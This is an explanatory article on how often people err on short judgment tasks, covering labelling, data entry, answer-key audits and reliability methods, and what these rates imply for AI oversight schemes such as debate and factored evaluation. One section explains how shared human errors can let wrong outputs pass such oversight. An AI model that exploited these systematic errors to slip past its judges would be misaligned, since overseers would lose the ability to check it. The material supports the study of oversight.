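# Human error rates on short judgment tasks and what they imply for overseeing AI

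## What counts as a human error on a short judgment task, and how is its rate measured?

A short judgment task is a small decision that one person can make from the material in front of them, usually within minutes, such as which label fits a photograph, whether a typed number matches the handwritten one, or whether one step of an argument follows from the evidence for it. Crowdsourcing platforms, clinical trials, factories and AI developers all rely on such decisions, and researchers have measured how often people get them wrong. Several proposals for supervising AI systems whose work nobody can check in full also depend on people answering many short questions, so the error rate on those questions limits how well the proposals can work.

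In one such task, a person reads a sentence and the passage it cites, then decides whether the passage supports the sentence. For *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected almost 11,000 of these decisions on AI-written answers from people whom the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had trained for the job. According to one sentence, Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages as 19, but the person checking it chose "no support". According to another sentence, Swift began dating the 19-year-old Harry Styles soon after a breakup. The person checking that one chose "full support", although the cited passage is a general introduction to an article about Swift's love life and doesn't mention Styles.

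The judge is the person who gives the verdict. The reference answer is the one counted as correct when tallying errors, and the error rate is the share of judgments that differ from the correct answer. The Styles verdict is a miss because the judge accepted something wrong, and the Jonas verdict is a false alarm because the judge rejected something right. Many AI papers call a miss a "false positive" because a false claim has passed as true, but by the usual convention an inspector who overlooks a cracked part has produced a "false negative". The terms "miss" and "false alarm" avoid this confusion. A checker's catch rate is the share of existing errors that the checker finds, or one minus the miss rate.

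### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose a judge's verdicts differ from the reference answers on 10 items in 100. Some of the ten may be slips and others mistakes, a distinction the psychologist James Reason bases on intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention, as when a physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams writes 5. A mistake happens when the plan itself is wrong, because the person lacked some knowledge or applied a rule where it did not fit. Reason's example is a junior doctor who doesn't adjust a dose because they don't know that kidney disease calls for a different one.

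The two verdicts about Swift probably differ in this way. Thakur and colleagues attribute false alarms like the Jonas one to careless reading, because they found that judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. They suspect that the misses occurred because judges relied on what they already knew about the topic. A judge who does that is deciding whether a claim is true instead of whether the passage says so, and more careful reading may not help.

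Competent people can also disagree on an item without anyone having made an error. The research organisation Ought (2020) asked people to judge claims about film reviews from short quotations. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The words "kids" and "brats" can describe teenagers or immature adults. The full review shows that one of the group is a college graduate, but a judge who has only the quotations can defend either reading. Unclear wording also causes disagreements of this kind. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), human judges and an AI judge agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim. Agreement was 81% when the analysis left out one system whose claims had confused the humans.

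*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to tell errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached, and decided which ones made sense. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still defends it. The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explained labels, and removing the errors left an average of 1.5 different labels per item. The pairs came from a collection of contested items, so the 11% of explained labels that annotators no longer stood by does not indicate the error rate on ordinary work. The method also misses errors when an annotator still holds the same misunderstanding a month later.

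Lastly, the judge may be right and the reference answer wrong. Ought rechecked nine supposedly false claims that its judges had accepted and found that three were not necessarily false. In a clearer case from *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automatic scorer marked 14 claims as unsupported, but two annotators working separately marked all 14 as supported. The scorer had been cutting off long passages after 1,500 characters. Anyone who used its output as the reference would have counted 14 errors against each annotator.

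### Random and shared errors

Errors also differ in whether other people would repeat them. A random error is one that another person, or the same person on another day, would probably not make on that item. Most slips are random. A shared error is one that most judges make on the same item, so asking more judges does not remove it. Reason illustrates shared errors with a children's game in which people are asked which tree an acorn comes from, what noise a frog makes, what you call a funny story, and then what you call the white of an egg. The vast majority wrongly answer "yolk". Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, borrows a sum from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. On the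 egg question, a panel of twenty would do no better than one person, and their agreement would make the wrong answer seem more certain.

When many people make the same error on an item, the error is due at least as much to the item as to the people judging it. Reason describes British studies of trains that ran past stop signals. A large proportion did so at a small number of signals, which points to badly placed or inconspicuous signals more than to careless drivers.

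Film reviews can also mislead several judges at once. In Ought's experiment, at least four people judged each step of an argument. In the analysis where nine false claims got through, a step passed only if the 25th-percentile rating was above 50%, so about three-quarters of the judges had to think the step more likely right than wrong. Scattered carelessness would seldom get a false claim past that threshold. In eight of the nine cases, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

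### Four ways to measure, and which way each one leans

The most direct method is to compare verdicts with known answers. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a systematic review, points out that anyone who claims to have measured accuracy implies that a gold standard exists. If the reference answers contain errors unrelated to the judge's, the method tends to overstate the error rate of a good judge, because the two kinds of error add up. For example, a judge who errs on 2% of yes-or-no items, scored against a key that is wrong on 5%, appears to err on 6.8%.

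Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found the effect in *DeepFact*, where the judge was a machine. Their fact-checking program agreed with 84.6% of the published labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but after auditing the disagreements they put its accuracy at 94.7%. The bias reverses when the judge and the key share an error, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key scores as correct.

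When no answer key exists, two people can judge the same items independently and their answers can be compared. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, call the resulting measure consistency and distinguish it from accuracy. The two annotators in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* differed on 6 of 100 claims when choosing between two verdicts. If every claim has one right answer, exactly one annotator was wrong on each of the six, which makes 6 errors in 200 judgments, or an average of 3% per person. Under that assumption, 3% is a minimum, because it leaves out claims that both annotators got wrong. Huang and colleagues object to using agreement as a proxy for correctness for this reason. Ambiguous claims can instead make the estimate too high, because people can disagree on them without either being wrong. A finer scale produces more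 of this disagreement. With four verdicts to choose from, the same two annotators differed on 9 claims.

A planted error is a known mistake that someone inserts into the work to measure the catch rate. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those that doctoral-level specialists were checking in AI-written research reports, and most of the hidden claims were real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. Working unaided, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. (Some claims in such reports take hours to verify, which puts this task at the far edge of "short".)

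Tests that use planted errors usually underestimate a judge's error rate. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite earlier work in which artificial errors were easy to spot. People who know that hidden tests exist also have a reason to take more care than usual. The specialists knew about the tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

Planting also changes the prevalence, which is the share of items a checker sees that are wrong. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 had been altered, whereas only 27% of the other claims in the test set lacked support. A judge who rejected every hidden claim without reading it would have scored about 84%, higher than the specialists. Accuracy on such a mix is therefore not very informative unless it is split into misses and false alarms.

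A deliberately planted error can also fail to make an item wrong. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had legal analysts judge a mix of genuine and deliberately corrupted citations, and used their agreement with the intended labels as evidence that the corruptions had worked. That agreement could measure the analysts' accuracy only if someone had checked the corruptions in another way.

The remaining method is re-examination by an expert, or by someone with more time. Unlike a mechanical comparison, an expert can recognise an ambiguous item or a wrong answer key, but experts seldom check every item. Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge re-assess 537 cases in which the original judge had disagreed with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they were testing as a substitute. Where the original judges had worked from scratch, the independent judge agreed with them 31% of the time and with GPT-4o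 51% of the time. In the other 18%, the original judge, GPT-4o and the independent judge each chose a different one of the three available labels, which gives little reason to treat the independent judge's label as final. The sample also excluded any errors that the original judge and GPT-4o shared. An audit confined to disagreements therefore understates the total number of errors, and it can only raise a score, as it did with SciFact.

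Anchoring also makes re-examination too lenient, because people are drawn toward an answer they have already seen. Judges gave the same label as GPT-4o on 56% of items when they labeled them without seeing its answer, and on 72% when they saw its label first. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap.

### The choice of denominator

One set of verdicts can yield several error rates. Of Ought's 49 claims, 25 were false and 24 were true. The judges' verdicts, combined under the 25th-percentile rule, were as follows.

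| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| True claims | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| All claims | 21 | 28 | 49 |

Nine misses in 49 verdicts is 18%, though Ought's own summary statistics for this rule fit eight misses slightly better than nine. Nine misses among the 25 false claims is a miss rate of 36%, or a catch rate of 64%. Nine among the 21 accepted claims is 43%, the figure that matters to somebody about to rely on the claims the judges accepted. This last rate depends heavily on the share of claims that are false. If 5% of the claims had been false instead of about half, and the judges had the same miss and false-alarm rates, fewer than 4% of the claims they accepted would have been false.

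In longer work, errors can be counted per action or per finished item. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports both rates for a medical study in which staff typed in every value twice to catch errors. At one site, the check found errors in 23,099 of 1,505,300 values (1.5%), and these errors affected the records of 659 of the 1,492 people in the study (44%). Panko follows the convention of human error research and counts errors per 100 actions, which suits comparisons between tasks. Someone who has to use a whole record or argument needs the rate per finished item.

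### How many clean items prove a low rate

A judge who makes no errors on a test may still have an error rate above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) made this point to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations without a single complication. It gives the rule that after n cases with no event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is 3/n, provided n is above 30. If the true error rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

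A test of 300 items with no errors supports an error rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, takes about 6,000 items with no errors. One error in those 6,000 raises the upper limit on the rate to about 0.08%, and showing a rate below 0.05% then takes roughly 9,500 items in total, with no further errors.

The n must also match the rate being measured. For a miss rate, n is the number of wrong items in the test, so if 5% of the items are wrong, establishing an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate takes 6,000 items rather than 300. The verdicts must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. Six thousand verdicts from one rested person in a quiet week are little guide to how a tired colleague would perform, and a test can't detect a shared error on some unusual kind of item if it contains no such items. The reference answers must also have a lower error rate than the one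 being tested. If 0.5% of them are wrong, a perfect judge would appear to make about 30 errors in 6,000 items.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule of three ignores what people already know. In their example, a new contrast agent for radiology has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a statistician who starts by assuming the new one is probably similar gets a limit of about 0.11%.

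They also show how a cautious limit can mislead. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the 3/n limit as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. Their method still depends on a good starting assumption, though. A judge on a familiar task may have a long record to base it on, but no such record exists for a new kind of item, or for an argument that a capable AI system has composed to persuade.

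### Why oversight of AI rests on short judgments

An oversight scheme is a procedure that turns human judgments into a decision about an AI system's output, and the two best-known designs both try to give people questions small enough to answer. Decomposition breaks a large question into pieces. In Ought's version, factored evaluation, different people each judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest, and the conclusion stands only if every step passes. In debate, two instances of an AI system argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who usually sees the whole exchange but has to settle only the points that decide the outcome. Geoffrey Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), describes the underlying computation as a tree with questions to humans at its leaves. Either design has a failure budget, which is the highest allowable rate of wrong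 final decisions, and every human judgment uses up part of it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, accordingly lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to work. Irving treats noise in the human answers as something a scheme can overcome by asking often enough, but systematic error, the theorist's term for error that people share, as needing a separate assumption.

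## How often do people slip on simple tasks they know how to do?

People who know the right answer still sometimes record the wrong one. Training and clear instructions prevent many mistakes, but these slips remain even when everyone understands the task. The rate of these slips is therefore roughly the lowest error rate to expect when an oversight scheme relies on one person giving one verdict.

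In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) reports that people err 0.2 to 0.5% of the time on mechanical actions, such as typing or pointing to a spreadsheet cell, and 2 to 5% of the time on acts that take some thought, such as writing a sentence, a formula or a line of code. Panko's 2016 survey lowers the bottom of the second range to 1% and adds calculating to the examples. The typing figure is imprecise because it covers "characters or words", and someone who mistypes 0.2% of characters gets about 1% of five-letter words wrong.

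The second range is better documented, mostly by companies whose inspectors read software line by line and counted the errors. Weller (1993) reported 1.9 errors per 100 lines from more than 6,000 inspections, and O'Neill (1994) reported 2.0 from the National Software Quality Experiment. Cohen (2006) found 3.2 per 100 lines across 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems, and Graden and Horsley (1986) found 3.7 per 100 across 2.5 million lines at AT&T. The newest of these four software collections is twenty years old. Panko compares them with 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got 3.9% of the cells wrong.

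Most of these error rates are for finished work, after people have had a chance to correct themselves. Two small experiments listed in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) found error rates of 9.3% and 21% in formulas before the developers could fix them. People do much of this correcting without suspecting that anything is wrong. Allwood (1984) recorded students solving mathematical problems and saw them go back over their work as a precaution. These routine checks often turned up errors that their more targeted searches had missed. A judge whose screen moves to the next item at the first key press can't go back and check.

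Small error rates add up quickly over many tasks. If each formula has a 2% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% in ten formulas and 87% in a hundred. People are poor judges of whether they have made an error. In one experiment that Panko describes, the median developer estimated a 10% chance of having made one, but 86% of the developers had.

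### Copying data

Clinical researchers have measured slips on a large scale, because every trial has to move patients' data into a database. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pools results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The rates below are shares of data fields.

| How the data reached the database | Pooled error rate | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
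| One person typed it from a form | 0.29% | 0.04–6.5% |
| Two people typed it separately and a third settled differences | 0.14% | 0.04–0.33% |
| Software read a scanned form | 0.74% | 0.02–3.6% |
| Someone found it in medical records | 6.57% | 0.7–27.8% |

The pooled rate for single entry falls inside Panko's range for mechanical actions. Searching medical records produces more than twenty times as many errors, but the person also has to find the right entry and interpret it before writing anything down. The error rate can be even higher when people extract data from journal articles. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study with an error rate of about 30% for people working alone, though that study counted even small discrepancies as errors.

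The true rates are probably somewhat higher than the pooled ones. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* warns that teams tend to publish their better results and choose counting rules that lower their reported error rates. For example, some teams count a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while others allow a window of several days. Such choices alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

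Few of the pooled studies compared methods directly, so the gap between single and double entry could partly reflect different forms or more careful teams. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, avoided this problem by processing the same questionnaires both ways. The forms came from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients and contained 21,608 check-box fields. Single entry left eight errors (0.037%) and double entry left one (0.005%).

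The single-entry rate is far lower than Panko's figures, mainly because Paulsen and colleagues counted every box as a field, and each question had several boxes. Counted per question, the rate is 0.17% (eight errors in 4,776 questions), close to the bottom of the mechanical range. Single entry also got two of the patients' 99 handwritten numbers wrong. That is far too small a sample to estimate a rate, but it hints that numbers are harder to copy than ticks. The researchers checked the paper forms only where the methods disagreed, so their counts leave out any errors the methods shared.

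### Are the rates constant across fields?

According to Panko, researchers in the 1980s found that error rates in different fields were nearly identical for similarly difficult tasks. If so, someone planning an oversight scheme could estimate the error rate for an untested judgment by looking up the rate for a similarly difficult task in another field.

The best evidence for this idea comes from software. Horner and Symons report that four decades of studies have consistently found about one to two observable errors per hundred lines of code, whatever the program is for. The rates in Panko's four collections are a little higher, but the highest is only about twice the lowest.

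Spreadsheet error rates fit the claim of constancy less well. In the experiments Panko tabulated in 2000, they range from 1% to 21% of cells. Some of that spread arises because experimenters counted different things, as with the uncorrected errors above. But even among undergraduates working alone, with errors counted over the whole spreadsheet, the rate was 2.1% in one experiment and 5.6% in another. The lower rate came from an exercise designed to be simple, so the gap could be explained by a difference in difficulty. That possibility makes the claim hard to test, because Panko's division into mechanical actions and complex thoughts is too coarse to predict which of two spreadsheet exercises should produce more errors.

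Data entry is a greater problem for the claim. The highest single-entry error rate in the clinical review is about 160 times the lowest, though the task is nominally the same. Differences in how studies counted errors explain some of this gap, and the forms and software checks surely varied too, but a planner would need to know about those differences.

Panko treats the regularity as firmer than this. He argues that if studies of spreadsheets had produced different error rates, "the spreadsheet research would certainly be wrong." But those studies are part of the evidence for the regularity, so different results would have been evidence against it. His ranges are a reasonable first guess for an untested task, but the real rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

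### How safety engineers predict error rates

Engineers in nuclear power and the process industries often need an error rate for a task that nobody has measured. They estimate it with human reliability analysis, which starts from a nominal error probability for that kind of task and adjusts it for the working conditions. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put ordinary performance at one error in 100 to one in 1,000 attempts, and exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. They call assuming lower rates unrealistic. Even one in 10,000 is hard to confirm, because by the 3/n rule it takes 30,000 attempts without an error.

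The estimates have wide margins. In one of Kelly and Boring's examples, the error probability has a median of 0.001 and an "error factor" of 5. The analyst multiplies the median by 5 to get the 95th percentile (0.005) and divides it by 5 to get the 5th percentile (0.0002), a 25-fold range.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) dates from the 1970s. Its manual, Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, is meant for quantifying errors and finding equipment and procedures that make them more likely. Panko reproduces the 1983 edition's multipliers for stress and experience. On a step-by-step task, moderately high stress doubles a skilled worker's error rate and quadruples that of a novice (someone with less than six months on the job). On a task that requires diagnosis and decisions, it multiplies the skilled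 worker's rate by 5 and the novice's by 10. Very low stress doubles the rate for both, presumably because attention drifts.

Without stress, experience makes less difference than one might expect. In THERP, novices err as often as skilled workers on step-by-step tasks and twice as often on tasks that require decisions. An experiment by Panko and Sprague (1999) fits this pattern. Business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience made errors in 1.1% of cells, compared with 2.1% for classmates with little or none. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 17 students in the experienced group, the experiment could easily have missed a real halving of the error rate.

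The other well-known method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), is simpler and applies to any industry. An analyst matches the task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability, and then picks from a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give the maximum multiplier as about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom. For each condition, the analyst judges what proportion P of the full effect is present and multiplies the nominal probability by (E − 1) × P + 1, where E is the maximum multiplier.

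Suppose a clerk's nominal error rate is 0.3%, about the pooled rate for single data entry. An analyst judges that time pressure has a fifth of its full effect, for a factor of (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3. If the work is also as boring as it could be, the second factor is 1.4, and the predicted error rate is 0.3% × 3 × 1.4, or about 1.3%. A colleague who judges that time pressure has half its full effect would get a factor of 6 and a prediction of about 2.5%, and the formula can't be used to tell which judgment is right.

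Evidence for the HEART multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 with usable error data, representative participants and at least ten people per condition. They judged 32 of the 38 original conditions fit for purpose, but a condition passed if new evidence supported it or if no new evidence contradicted it. One that passed, a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, has had no systematic research. They raised the multipliers for the other six, in one case from 1.2 to 3. The review isn't an independent test, because Williams devised HEART and his consultancy helped fund the work. However, Bell and Williams cite outside validation studies in which HEART's predictions broadly correlated with known data.

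They say the size of each effect is uncertain, but not its existence or its rank among the others. The tables are therefore more useful for comparing two ways of organising a task than for predicting either one's error rate. Kelly and Boring likewise recommend basing estimates on data about actual performance, though they note that one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's databases for this purpose is no longer supported.

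### Slips in an AI oversight study

People judging AI behavior can press the wrong key even when they have the right verdict in mind. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied AI agents that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. They compared human verdicts with a rule-based program's decisions about when a supervisor should intervene. One annotator judged 60 episodes without knowing whether each came from the original agent or a corrected version. In three of them, the annotator meant to press "y" but pressed "n".

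Those three key presses lowered the measured agreement between the annotator and the program from a kappa of 0.921 to 0.791. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. These values are consistent with five disagreements in 60 episodes before the slips were corrected and two afterward, so most of the apparent differences of judgment were slips. The values are also consistent with "y" meaning "intervene", which would make all three slips misses.

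Three slips in 60 verdicts is 5%, at least ten times Panko's rate for mechanical actions, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, and the researchers reported no slips in another 60 verdicts from the same annotator. The count could also be too low if they checked for slips only where the annotator and the program disagreed.

A yes-or-no key press also lacks protections that other kinds of entry have. A mistyped word is often not a word, and the data-entry software that Paulsen and colleagues used had limits on the permitted range of values, but a wrong "n" looks the same as a correct one. Asking judges to confirm or briefly explain each verdict would give them a chance to notice a slip, though people are much less reliable at finding errors than at avoiding them.

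## How often are human labels and answer keys wrong?

Auditors have found faults in published labels and answer keys, at rates ranging from 0.15% to 42% of items. A published label or key should be more reliable than one person's verdict, because several people have often looked at an item before anyone uses it. Labels and keys matter for oversight because researchers use them to score both AI systems and the people who judge those systems.

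### Labels in ten standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten collections of images, text and sound that researchers use to compare AI models. They could not check every label by hand, since one collection alone holds 50 million sketches. They used an algorithm to flag labels that might be wrong, and crowd workers reviewed those.

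The algorithm uses a classifier that gives each item a probability for every possible label. The classifier has not trained on that item, since otherwise it could repeat the published label. From these probabilities, the algorithm estimates how often items with one label really belong under another, such as how many pictures labelled "lobster" show crabs. It adds up these estimates to get an expected number of wrong labels. It then calculates a margin for each item by taking the probability of the published label and subtracting the highest probability of any other label. If a picture labelled "lobster" gets 5% for lobster and 90% for crab, its margin is −85 percentage points. The algorithm flags items from the lowest margin upward until it has flagged the expected number.

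Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, then judged each flagged item beside clear examples of the published label and the algorithm's alternative. They could choose either label, both or neither. The published label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose it. For the two largest collections, the workers saw a random sample of the flagged items and the researchers scaled up the result.

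Across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, and the confirmed errors made up an average of 3.3% of items. In the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers commonly use as a test, they made up about 6%. The table shows seven of the ten datasets. Its last column gives a stricter count, which leaves out items where the workers split or said that both labels fit.

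| Dataset | Flags confirmed | Labels counted as errors | Majority chose the alternative or "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 20% | 0.54% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 26% | 5.85% | 3.55% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 54% | 5.83% | 3.44% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55% | 2.90% | 0.69% |
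| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 73% | 3.90% | 1.61% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 75% | 10.12% | 6.97% |

The published count treats a photograph labelled "hamster" as an error if it also shows a cup. The stricter count leaves out such cases, which lowers the average across the nine datasets with a breakdown from 3.5% to 2.0%. The drop is largest for the film reviews, where no answer got a majority on 552 of the 725 supposed errors. Most of the published 2.9% error rate for those reviews is therefore uncertainty about what the reviewer thought of the film.

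### What the algorithm missed

Northcutt and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because the workers never saw the items that the algorithm had not flagged. To see how many errors the estimate missed, they had experts examine one unflagged photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one flagged photograph from each of the 934 classes that had any. The experts looked up unfamiliar animals and objects, and spent 67 seconds per image, compared with five for the crowd workers.

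They found problems with the labels on 16% of the unflagged photographs. Unflagged photographs make up 89% of the set, so this raises ImageNet's estimated error rate by about 14 percentage points, from 6% to about 20%.

More than half of the faults in unflagged images were again cases where both labels fit. About 9% of ImageNet's labels name the wrong thing, after excluding such cases and weighting the experts' verdicts on flagged and unflagged images by their shares of the set. So ImageNet's error rate is about 6%, 9% or 20%, depending on who checked and whether a correct but incomplete label counts as wrong.

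Of the flagged photographs that both groups reviewed, the crowd workers found errors in 42% and the experts in 41%. But the workers chose the algorithm's alternative label for 25% of the images and the experts for only 18%, because the experts more often decided that neither label was right. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts knew of a better label than the two on offer. If so, some workers chose the less wrong of two wrong labels, and the same could happen whenever an AI system supplies the options.

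Most of the wrong labels were also systematic: people repeatedly confused the same pairs of classes. Image classifiers learn such patterns. On the ImageNet photographs whose labels the workers had corrected, a large model called NASNet ranked first of 34 when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. A much smaller model, ResNet-18, went from last to first. Part of the reversal could be an artefact, because ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, had proposed the corrected labels. Across the whole validation set, removing the errors did not change the ranking.

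### One person's verdict and a group's

The error rate of published labels is weak evidence of how often individual labelers are wrong. In the ImageNet review, at least two experts judged each image separately. They agreed on 77% of the images and settled the other 23% by going through them together. If exactly two experts saw each image and every image had one best answer, at least 11.5% of the individual verdicts were wrong. The rate for ordinary images is probably lower, since the algorithm had flagged nearly half of the images in this review.

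Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, show what such a discussion can add. Their panel of five reviewed 676 images that a strong classifier had apparently got wrong, even though an earlier group of experts had already drawn up lists of acceptable labels for the set. In the example behind the title, the label was "dough" and the classifier answered "bagel" for a bagel before baking. The panel decided that about 44% of the apparent mistakes were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the reference label. That raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. (As in the SciFact audit, the score could only rise.)

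In a fair number of cases, one panelist noticed something the other four had missed, and the panel changed its verdict. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, the panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in and looked up that city's cabs. If the panelists had voted separately, the other four would often have outvoted the one who had the evidence.

Individuals often disagree with the group on matters of taste. *TasteBench* (2026) uses untrained panelists' ratings of food products, and compares each person's ranking of two products with the average of everyone else on the panel. The median panelist agreed with the others on 65% of pairs, and at least a quarter of the 627 panelists did no better than guessing. The panel's average was far more consistent, with a reliability of 0.825 between one half of the panel and the other. The other 35% is a rate of disagreement,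 not error, because someone can prefer the less popular product without being wrong.

Publishing only the most common label hides such disagreement. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, note that evaluators usually collect three to five labels per item and keep only the most common one. If 30% of people would give the minority answer to a question, three people picked at random will all give the majority answer 34% of the time (0.7³), and their labels will show no disagreement. In one set of Pandita and Homan's simulations, with 1,000 items, an evaluator needed at least 25 raters per item to tell two similar models apart by how well they matched human judgments.

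### Answer keys for difficult questions

The highest rates come from tests that specialists wrote to be hard. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a researcher in the field several hours. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, initially estimated in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that 7% of the problems were erroneous, because of either a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the key or the checking program. In May 2026, a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

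A month later, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, for a total of 147, or 42%. Some of the corrections may have been minor, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the first estimate of 7%, but even the third of problems with "fatal" flags is nearly five times that estimate. Faults were no more common in the most difficult tier (19 of 50 problems, or 38%) than in the rest (128 of 300, or 43%).

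Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 questions from many fields, has similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine each question, answer and explanation, with AI models' attempts as a further check. They passed 668 questions (27%) unchanged, revised 1,143 (46%) and could not settle the other 689 (28%).

The 73% includes questions with correct answers, because reviewers passed a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity, and some revisions changed only the explanation, which isn't scored. Among the biology and medicine questions that didn't pass, 38% had an invalid answer. If about a quarter of the questions in those fields passed, as in the exam as a whole, roughly 28% of all answers in those fields were wrong.

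FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, got a similar figure with a different method. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. Both teams combined experts with AI models, so they could have made some of the same errors.

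One correction by Zhai and colleagues shows how hard it can be to say that an answer key is wrong. The question was about a way of speeding up language models in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what the acceptance rate should be when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers when the model drafts than when it checks. The reviewers changed the answer to exactly 1, which follows from the mathematics of the method, though an engineer who had watched the real system run might still prefer the original.

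Most of the faulty answers were not borderline like this. The models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, so much of what had looked like AI error was human error in the key.

The newest audit of this kind, *From Small to Large* (2026), used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the published answers to 612 medical questions. The four leading models under test had disagreed on 445 of them, all twelve models had missed 107, and the other 60 were a random sample of questions that all twelve had solved. Claude chose its own answer before it rated the published one, and wasn't told which group a question came from. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the answer key, then re-examined all 136 of Claude's flags and upheld 125.

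The flagged questions make up 20% of those examined, but nine in ten of the examined questions were chosen because models had disagreed on them or missed them, so the rate for the whole test must be much lower. The flagged questions also include some with an equally good alternative answer and some whose answers were correct when written. Removing the flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions, and an AI auditor may reject a correct answer key for the same reason the other models missed the question.

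Answer keys for ordinary exams seem to contain fewer errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The researchers rechecked every question on which at most one AI model had matched the key, and found two wrong keys, both among the 25 questions of a high-school exam. That error rate of 2.7% is also a minimum, because the review would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched.

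### How wrong keys get into hard tests

One reason answer keys contain errors is that reviewers make short judgments on hard questions that take longer to check. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to verify the answer in full.

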